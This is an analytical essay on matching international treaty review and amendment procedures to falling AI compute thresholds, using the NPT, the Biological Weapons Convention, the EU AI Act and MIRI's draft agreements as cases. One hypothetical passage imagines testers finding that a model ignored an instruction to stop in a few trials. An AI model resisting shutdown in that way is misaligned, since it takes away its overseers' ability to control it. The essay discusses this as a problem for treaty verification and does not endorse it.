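# Matching treaty review cycles to the pace of AI capability change

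## How treaties are reviewed, renewed and changed

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments have long used treaties to limit weapons and pollution, and since 2023 researchers and campaigners have proposed using them to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these proposals rest on a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) above which training an AI model needs special oversight or permission. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and explain that compute thresholds are appealing because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because the chips come from a concentrated supply chain that governments can monitor.

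A compute threshold written into a treaty stays fixed while developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations each year. Suppose a treaty requires international approval for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and assume for illustration that efficiency doubles every year. After five years, a developer could use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one thirty-second of the threshold, to train a model that would have needed approval when the treaty began. Treaties are commonly reviewed every five years, so by the first review the threshold would no longer cover a range of powerful systems.

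Governments could respond to changes in AI capabilities in six ways, which public discussion often confuses. They can review the treaty, amend it, update a technical limit inside it, renew it if it has a fixed term, withdraw from it, or meet in emergency session. These differ in who decides, by what vote, and whether states must then ratify the result, which means giving formal consent at home, often through a vote in parliament.

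### Six operations on one threshold

A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which the parties (the states that have joined a treaty) assess how it is working. The time between these conferences is the review interval. Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, for example, provides for a conference five years after the treaty takes effect, and a majority of the parties can call another every five years after that. Delegates at NPT reviews work by consensus to produce a final document, which states do not ratify.

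A review conference might agree unanimously that the imaginary threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is out of date and urge a cut to 10²⁵. The legal limit would still be 10²⁶, because the states ratified that number and their delegates had no power to replace it. A developer who trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would break no rule. The conference's declaration could still help in interpreting the treaty. Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, an agreement among the parties about what their treaty means counts in its interpretation. Scholefield and colleagues note that specialists disagree about whether a threshold should count only a model's initial training or also later refinement and everyday use. A review conference could settle which of these operations count towards the limit, even though it could not change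 the limit itself.

Changing the number itself normally takes an amendment. Any party to the NPT may propose one, and a third of the parties can demand a conference to consider it. Approval takes a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The amendment becomes legally binding only once the same kind of majority has ratified it. No amendment to the NPT has ever completed this procedure.

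Even a successful amendment can leave different parties bound by different thresholds. Under the general rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. If sixty of a hundred states ratified the lower threshold, their developers would need approval above 10²⁵ FLOP, while developers in the other forty could go up to 10²⁶ without it, and training runs could move there. Some treaties avoid the split by delaying every amendment until all parties accept it. One holdout, a party that withholds its consent to win concessions or block the outcome, can then keep the old threshold in force for everyone. Both designs have a revision lag, the time between the start of a revision and the day the new rule applies. Provisional application, which means applying an amendment before it enters into force, can shorten the lag, but only for states that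 agree to it.

Negotiators can also plan for this by giving the number its own, easier amendment procedure. They put it in a technical annex, or assign it to a committee or agency, and specify in advance who may change it and by what majority. States ratify that procedure with the treaty and need not ratify each new number. Domestic AI rules have been drafted the same way. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act leaves revision of its compute threshold to the EU's AI Office, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left it to the Secretary of Commerce, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have left it to a state agency. For the imaginary treaty, the authorised body would vote, and 10²⁵ would become the legal limit on the date it fixed. The drawback is that a government that joins accepts in advance numbers it has not seen, so it may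 insist on a right to object or on a rule of consensus, either of which brings back some of the delay.

Renewal extends how long a treaty lasts without changing its contents. The NPT had an initial term of twenty-five years, after which a conference had to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. That conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The parties agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, according to the summary sheet *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011). The text of the decision, reproduced on the history website America's Best History, bases the extension on the existence of a majority in favor of it. States did not have to ratify the extension because they had accepted this way of deciding when they joined.

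A treaty with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. If it lapses, all its obligations end, including the threshold of 10²⁶. If the parties renew it without changing its terms, the same outdated threshold applies for another term. The expiry date gives them an occasion to negotiate a new threshold but doesn't guarantee one. Much therefore depends on the default, the rule that applies when the parties agree on nothing by the deadline. In that case, a permanent treaty keeps the old limit, whereas a treaty with a sunset clause leaves no limit in place.

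Withdrawal needs no vote. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and is not among the 188 parties counted in the 2011 summary sheet. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave unilaterally only if the parties meant to permit this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. If a state withdrew from the imaginary AI treaty, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶ for everyone else and no longer apply to the state that left, though the threat of leaving can still influence negotiations.

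The last mechanism is the extraordinary session, a meeting outside the regular schedule. Depending on the treaty, the secretariat may call one, or a set number of parties may demand one. Some designs add a trigger, an event or measured value that obliges the parties to meet or act. An extraordinary session lets the parties meet sooner but usually gives them no additional powers, so parties that can only issue declarations at regular meetings can usually do no more in an emergency. Changing the 10²⁶ figure within weeks would require both a quick way to meet and a quick way to update the number.

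### What exists in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits the capabilities of AI systems or the compute that developers may use to train them. Governments can join one binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signing alone does not bind a state to the convention's obligations, and as of late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

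The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Only the EU, which is not a member state, has ratified, so four are still missing. Even if all four arrived at the end of December 2026, the three-month waiting period in Article 30 means the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. Until then there is no Conference of the Parties, where members would discuss how the convention is working. Hoxtell (November 2025) wrote in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the convention would probably get enough ratifications eventually, but that the United States, which signed on the first day, was highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

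Once in force, the convention would offer four of the six operations in some form: review, emergency session, amendment and withdrawal. Under Article 23 the parties "consult periodically", with no fixed interval. The Council's Secretary General calls the conference whenever necessary, which amounts to an emergency procedure, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers (the foreign ministers of the member states) asks. The conference can make recommendations and propose amendments, but Article 28 gives approval to the Committee of Ministers. An amendment takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it, so a single party can block a change by never replying. Leaving is much easier, since a party can give notice without a reason and is out three to four months later. The convention has no expiry date, so the parties have nothing to renew. It also contains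 no technical limits, so it has no special procedure for them.

That absence is deliberate. The negotiators wrote general duties, such as protecting privacy and making AI systems open to oversight, which apply to any activity involving AI. Hoxtell argues that this lets the convention absorb new developments without amendment, and points to the Council's convention on cybercrime, which has stayed in use for more than two decades because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies. The argument is sound, but a treaty without numerical limits also gives developers no limit to observe. The convention's scope has wide gaps as well. It leaves out national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule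 of law, so most large training runs would fall outside it.

A limit could still be added later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, defines a framework convention as one in which states first accept broad duties and then specify them in further agreements called protocols. The preamble to the Council's convention allows for such additions. But a protocol with a compute threshold would in practice be a new treaty, binding only the states that ratified it. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid with a wide scope and, where states already agree, firm obligations from the start, because many framework conventions have been ineffective.

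Most other international texts on AI, such as the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding in 27 countries, but its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP puts extra duties on developers of models above it and does not cap training. Talks between the United States and China have produced no treaty. The remaining texts are unofficial drafts, including one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Scholefield and colleagues compare others, all from 2023 and 2024, whose controls start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a higher threshold, such as the researcher Tolga Bilge's draft, which would forbid training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With so little agreement on where controls should start, any treaty would probably need to correct its threshold even if the technology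 stopped changing.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about regulation in general, suggest revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months". But Villalobos and Maas found that most proposals for new AI institutions omit any detailed analysis of treaty design, which includes the voting rules and defaults that determine whether a meeting leads to any change.

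There are four views on how to fill that gap. Some want a permanent treaty, so that the limits never lapse, with a review every five years. Others want short review cycles, with a technical body updating the limits in between. A third group wants a sunset clause, under which the agreement expires unless the parties renew it. A fourth would hold meetings in response to events such as a serious accident or a jump in capability. These groups disagree on five points: how fast an AI agreement goes out of date, whether governments can revise a treaty in time, whether an expiry date leads to a new agreement or only a lapse, whether emergency sessions meet and decide soon enough to matter, and whether frequent renewal tires governments and strengthens holdouts.

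## The case for a permanent treaty reviewed every five years

Supporters of a permanent treaty would hold a review conference every five years and otherwise leave the agreement alone. Their main argument is that permanence helps governments plan. To comply with limits on AI, a government would have to build an inspectorate, keep a register of large data centres and make companies give up profitable training runs. It has more reason to do all this if it expects its rivals to face the same limits in twenty years. France's delegate, speaking for the European Union, made a similar argument in 1995, when he told the other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that permanence increases the confidence between states on which both disarmament and civilian nuclear technology depend (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995).

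Infrequent reviews also take little time and money. The NPT's parties hold a four-week conference every five years, preceded by three preparatory meetings of about ten working days each. *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out this timetable, which adds up to about fifty working days of formal meetings every five years. The parties share the costs, which are modest. In May 2026, China complained that the United States had not paid $420,000 in contributions, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

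Because a review conference cannot rewrite the treaty, governments also get few chances to renegotiate its terms. A renewal date, by contrast, lets a reluctant party demand concessions in exchange for its consent. If a review fails, the existing limits stay in force. The NPT is the best test of these claims because it has been both a fixed-term and a permanent treaty.

### What the parties traded for permanence

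The NPT took effect in March 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and other states without nuclear weapons objected, and the negotiators settled on a term of twenty-five years. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

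By 1995 many non-nuclear states thought the nuclear powers had not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. Malaysia's delegate pointed out that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970. The approaching end of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term gave these states leverage, because any extension needed the support of a majority of the parties.

*ACRONYM Report No.7* (Acronym Institute, 1995) records that 175 of the 178 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) attended the 1995 conference on its extension. Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later, bringing the total to 111, a majority of the parties. Indonesia and thirteen others wanted rolling extensions of twenty-five years. Canada's side could have won a vote, but a contested vote would have been a poor start for a permanent treaty. *The NPT in 1995*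 (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) explains that the parties wanted consensus on so important a decision, and this gave the minority bargaining power.

Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a stronger review process and a set of agreed principles. These included completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, early negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. According to the Acronym Institute, the Arab states, led by Egypt, made their agreement depend on progress over Israel's nuclear programme and obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A Canadian ambassador summed up the package as "permanence with accountability".

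The conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote on 11 May 1995, though several states recorded their discontent. Malaysia said that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently. Nigeria warned that an indefinite extension would remove the urge to negotiate disarmament, and Iran called the extension "conditional".

Nigeria's warning has held up fairly well. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force because it lacks ratification by nine required states, including China, Russia and the United States. There is no treaty on nuclear material for weapons and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. Later reviews added thirteen practical steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010, which CIRGOM (2026), a research group at Université Laval in Quebec, describes as largely unimplemented. The nuclear powers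 got a permanent treaty immediately in exchange for promises the other parties could not enforce. An AI treaty could repeat this if states without advanced AI companies accepted permanent limits in exchange for, say, a future share of the technology's benefits, because they would lose most of their leverage once the treaty became permanent.

### Three reviews without an agreed outcome

The last three NPT reviews ended without an agreed final document. The 2015 review failed when the United States, with British and Canadian support, rejected the terms for a conference on the Middle East zone. Support for that zone had been part of the deal that made the treaty permanent twenty years earlier. The next review, delayed from 2020 to 2022 by the pandemic, failed when Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Preparations for the third review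 also went badly. Arms Control Today's *States-Parties Prepare for NPT Review Conference* (2025) describes how Iran kept the chair's summary of the 2023 preparatory meeting off the official record, and how Russia had a footnote added in 2024 saying the new summary was no basis for future work.

The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a last-minute rush by issuing a first draft on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022 delegates had waited until the final week for a first draft (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Four revisions followed Viet's draft, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. Delegates tried to go through the second revision in order but had not finished the preamble after two full sessions, and Viet moved the talks behind closed doors.

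The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Viet had already annoyed several European states, Japan and South Korea by cutting paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, together removed language committing them to begin disarmament negotiations.

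On the last day Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to the conference. The United States then tried to have the section on improving future reviews adopted separately, but Russia and China opposed this. The Netherlands, speaking for 31 states, had proposed holding the next conference in 2030 to make up for the pandemic delay. Viet found no consensus for that either, and the parties settled on 2031, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026).

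None of this changed any state's legal duties. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the treaty's commitments and obligations remain. States without nuclear weapons still may not acquire them, international inspectors still have their mandate, and the nuclear powers must still negotiate disarmament in good faith.

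Indonesia's alternative of rolling twenty-five-year periods from 1995 would have brought the first renewal in 2020, and the pandemic would probably have pushed it into the 2022 conference that Russia blocked. The treaty might well have survived, since Malaysia described the rolling plan as indefinite extension in all but name. But because the treaty was permanent, governments did not have to decide its future a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

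### Erosion or resilience

Observers disagree about what three failures in a row mean. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) argues that the treaty is resilient. When it opened for signature in 1968, many people feared that dozens of states would have nuclear weapons within a generation. Today nine do. NTI compares the reviews to the annual UN climate summits, which often produce weak results but keep governments talking within a common framework. Failed reviews aren't new, either. Only four of the eleven conferences (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) agreed on a final declaration, and even the 1995 conference did not.

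On the other side, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that this is "not a temporary rough patch". It notes that Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, whereas several states were ready to do so in 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, blames the nuclear powers, none of which, in his view, can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament duties. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, argues that a treaty needs outcome documents because its strength comes from its political authority and from states' continued investment in it. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime" on the day, but less than two weeks later said it was disappointing but not surprising.

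Whether states leave is a better test than the mood in New York. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, before the present run of failures, but Iran may be next. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covers the debate in November. Ten days later, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said it could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave. If Iran did leave, the more direct causes would be the attacks on its territory and its dispute with inspectors. Still, the episode weakens the argument from planning, since any party can leave the NPT within three months.

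It is also hard to credit permanence with the treaty's success. The NPT had 178 parties by the 1995 conference, compared with 191 now, so nearly all of them joined while it still had an end date. Many of the states that might have built a bomb had already decided against it by then. Twenty-five years may be long enough for governments to plan around. Since 1995, permanence has clearly protected the core prohibition from quarrels about other subjects. But it has not helped the parties agree on anything new, which the parties to an AI treaty would need to do far more often because its limits would go out of date.

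### Whether a broad purpose can replace a number

The objection to permanence is that a fixed limit becomes outdated between reviews. A compute threshold set in 2027 would not be formally reviewed until 2032, or until 2037 if the 2032 conference failed. Supporters of permanence can reply that, instead of a threshold, the treaty could state a purpose, such as preventing AI systems that could cause mass harm, which would apply to whatever developers build next. Hoxtell defends the Council of Europe's AI convention on similar grounds.

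The best precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. It is also permanent, and its parties review it about every five years. Under Article I, they may never make or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for peaceful purposes, whatever their origin or method of production. The treaty does not list forbidden germs, so its wording, which predates genetic engineering, covers engineered germs without amendment. Successive review conferences have confirmed that Article I applies to new developments in biology.

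The reviews have done much less about compliance. In 1986 the parties agreed on confidence-building measures, a yearly exchange of information on subjects including high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they expanded it in 1991. The measures are not legally binding, and for most of their history fewer than half of the parties took part. The parties have never amended the convention. During its first two decades the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

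An attempt to add binding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The 2022 review ended what its president called "a 21-year-old deadlock" by creating a working group, whose mandate extends to "possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). By late August 2026 the group had agreed on most of its text, including the section on confidence-building measures, and nearly all of the part on what future verification talks should cover. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the group had only five working days left, in December, and that the president of the 2022 review feared the process could implode. If the group succeeds, the 2027 review will receive recommendations for more talks about verification,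 more than fifty years after the convention entered into force.

A broad purpose can keep a treaty's scope current for decades, but it leaves each government to judge its own compliance. *BWC Article X* (2025) describes this problem in the Biological Weapons Convention's duty to share biology for peaceful purposes. With no protocol and little institutional support, each party interprets for itself what the duty covers and what counts as meeting it.

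An AI treaty could borrow the wording of Article I. The parties could promise never to build or use AI systems of types, or with abilities, that have no peaceful justification, and never to run systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down. The first promise would cover an AI model trained specifically to design pathogens, however little compute its developer used. Negotiators could also add specific bans that contain no numbers, such as a rule that only a person may decide to launch nuclear weapons, which would still be clear decades later.

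General-purpose models are much harder to cover this way. In biology, the quantity of a material often shows its purpose, since nobody needs a tonne of anthrax to develop a vaccine. The amount of compute doesn't show a developer's purpose in the same way, because a company can truthfully say that it is training its largest model for medicine, software and education, even if the finished model could also help someone make a weapon. The peaceful-purposes test would therefore allow almost all of the large training runs that most proposals for an AI treaty aim to control.

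The promise about correction and shutdown addresses the danger more directly, but someone would have to decide when a system breaks it. Testers might find that a model ignored an instruction to stop in two trials out of ten thousand. Whether that breaks the promise depends on a numerical pass mark. Tests on a finished model also come too late for a rule that requires permission before training. Developers have to know beforehand whether their projects are large enough to need permission, and inspectors have to know which data centres to visit. They can work this out from compute thresholds, chip counts and notice periods, but not from a statement of purpose.

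A review conference could supply some of this by agreeing on how to interpret the treaty's purpose, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have done for new science, but it would need consensus. At the 2026 NPT review conference, the first draft mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons and reducing the risks that emerging technologies add. The fourth revision mentioned neither.

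The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a figure of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. That figure is not in the NPT. A treaty can therefore combine permanent duties with adjustable numbers, provided that some body has the authority to set the numbers. The agency has been able to keep the same plutonium figure for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. But the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so an AI agency would have to revise its figure several times between review conferences.

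## The case for short review cycles and limits updated in between

Supporters of short review cycles accept that an AI agency would have to change its figures often, and they want the treaty to give it the power to do so from the start. Governments would meet every one to three years to check how the agreement is working. Between meetings, a standing technical body would adjust the compute thresholds and other fast-changing numbers.

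The meetings would still matter, because some changes in AI can't be handled by adjusting a number. A technical body could cut a threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. But if developers learned to build powerful systems without large numbers of specialised chips, a limit on training compute would miss those systems however low the body set it, and governments would have to rewrite the agreement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted two versions of such an agreement. In both, governments would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers could build it safely. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. People who find that too pessimistic can still learn from the drafts, because the procedures for updating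 limits would work the same way in a milder treaty.

### MIRI's two drafts

The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All the parties would meet at least once a year. A council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would oversee a technical staff led by a Director-General.

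The Director-General would propose changes to thresholds and technical definitions. Council members would look for consensus, but if they had not reached it after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change the compute thresholds immediately. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

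Changes to the treaty's main text would be much slower. Under Article XIV of the book's draft, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, however, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a government that never replies can't block it, whereas it could under the Council of Europe's AI convention. The parties would hold a review conference in Geneva every three years.

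MIRI's second version, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has far fewer decision-makers. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other states later. The council would decide by consensus, and any member could veto any decision of a Coalition Technical Body, which would do the work of the earlier draft's technical staff. Amendments would also need only the council's consensus. The Director-General would keep the thirty-day emergency power. All parties could attend a review conference after three years and every three years after that, though Scher and colleagues add that this interval may need to be shorter.

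Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such a small council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without both. An agreement can also respond fastest when few parties have to approve a change. They concede that neither government is ready to sign such an agreement.

The second draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would have exceeded the ceiling, since it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They are this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by the time an agreement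 took effect. Other proposals set much higher ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that specify a ban, with ceilings from MIRI's 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

A three-year review interval would be too long if these thresholds stayed fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer wouldn't have to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

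The second draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods, so that the numbers go out of date more slowly. Its authors are "not excited" about restricting research but see no other way. An agreement without those restrictions would depend much more on its technical body.

That body would also have to keep its limits consistent. Anyone could keep up to sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Running at full speed, sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes cheating impractical. If the body lowered the ban's threshold to 10²³ FLOP, the same chips would reach it in about ten weeks, so the body would probably have to lower the chip limit too. MIRI's *Summary* compares sixteen chips to the cluster at a well-funded university lab, so a lower limit would subject many more academic researchers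 to inspection.

To decide when to change a limit, the body could test models that developers train within the limits and measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Diplomats at a review conference would rarely have such good evidence.

### Limits built into the chips

In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building part of a treaty's verification and enforcement into AI chips. Each sufficiently powerful AI chip would carry a security processor that could prove what the chip had been used for and restrict its later use. An international body would agree on a trusted design, oversee production and set the cut-off for which chips need the processor. Aarne and Petrie accept that any cut-off will be imperfect and argue that governments should keep monitoring and renegotiating it.

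In one version of the proposal, the chips would enforce a set of rules that the parties could update. A new compute limit could then reach data centres as software, without each government having to write it into national law first. The rules would expire after a limited time to keep everyone up to date, and the chips would then fall back on a basic set. So a government presumably couldn't keep its chips on an old limit for years by ignoring the new one.

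The parties would still have to agree on each update. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consensus among designated approvers, to prevent abuse, or a supermajority. The technology would put decisions into effect sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the negotiations before them. It would also take time to build, because commercial security chips probably aren't secure enough for rival states to trust. One option is for each bloc to make its own processor and for the device to lock if the two give different results.

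### A threshold the EU can change

The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like this. It treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate smaller models too. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

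Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold current through delegated acts, which become law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Either institution can extend the three-month deadline for objections by another three months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this procedure as a way to keep up with more efficient algorithms without a full parliamentary vote.

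Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the Commission's power over the threshold still runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. No single government can block a delegated act, and no national parliament has to ratify one.

Even so, the threshold has not moved. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief governments on an update (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although companies were expected to release dozens of models above the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a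 looming test*).

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. They also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The article-by-article text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 51, and *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in September. The threshold now matters more because, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

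This record is awkward for supporters of delegated updating. The Commission proposed the wider amendments in November 2025, and they were in force by the end of July 2026. The full legislature rewrote large parts of the Act in about eight months, while the Commission did not change the one number it could have changed by a quicker route.

Part of the explanation may be that the Commission has a quick procedure but no deadline for using it. Under Article 112, it must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, but this check does not cover the compute threshold. It must also report every four years on matters such as supervision and transparency, starting in August 2028, and on the Act as a whole, starting in August 2029. The 2026 amendments did not change this timetable. MIRI's second draft has a similar weakness. The technical body's tests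 are meant to show whether the thresholds need revising, but the body has no deadline for deciding.

The EU's experience also shows that a compute threshold can become too low as well as too high. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As companies spend more on compute, more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP without being among the most advanced, which is an argument for raising the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. MIRI wants to keep AI below a fixed level of danger, so its threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. A treaty that only told its technical body to keep the threshold "up to date" would leave governments free to demand either a higher or a lower one.

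Changing the limit also can't fix a problem with what it measures. *Beyond Training* points out that the existing thresholds count only the compute used to train a model and attach no duties to the compute used to run it. A model may perform much better when its operator lets it work longer on each problem, even though its training compute stays the same. To fix this, a technical body would need the power to change what counts towards the limit, which governments may be more reluctant to hand over than the power to change a figure.

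### Who controls the number

The main objection to this approach is that governments will not let a technical body rewrite their obligations. Foreign officials could lower a limit and stop projects on which a state's companies have spent billions. The book's version of MIRI's draft is especially vulnerable to this objection. A quorum is ten of the fifteen council members, so six votes could be enough to change a threshold even if both the United States and China objected. It is hard to imagine either government accepting that.

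The second draft's consensus rule meets the objection, at least for the leading powers, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have to follow a new limit for more than thirty days against its will. Scher and colleagues add that the rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits, because no government could loosen them alone.

Other countries would get much less protection, because they would be bound by thresholds and amendments they could not vote on. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. France, India or the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines,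 would probably demand a seat on the council before accepting this.

Each new council member would have a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a proposed change. Two members would both agree 81% of the time, but all fifteen members of a larger council would agree only about 21% of the time.

Even two members could be slow to agree. The protection against loosening works only against deliberate changes, and a compute threshold becomes looser every year unless it is lowered. A government that wants weaker limits therefore doesn't have to propose them. It can withhold its consent to a lower threshold, or ask for a concession in return.

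Suppose testers find that a new method gets the same ability from 10²³ FLOP that used to take 10²⁴. The Director-General cuts the ceiling to 10²³ the same day. One of the two governments, which has a company already using the method, asks for more evidence. On the thirty-first day the ceiling returns to 10²⁴, and the company can carry on. MIRI's text leaves open whether the Director-General could then impose the same cut again.

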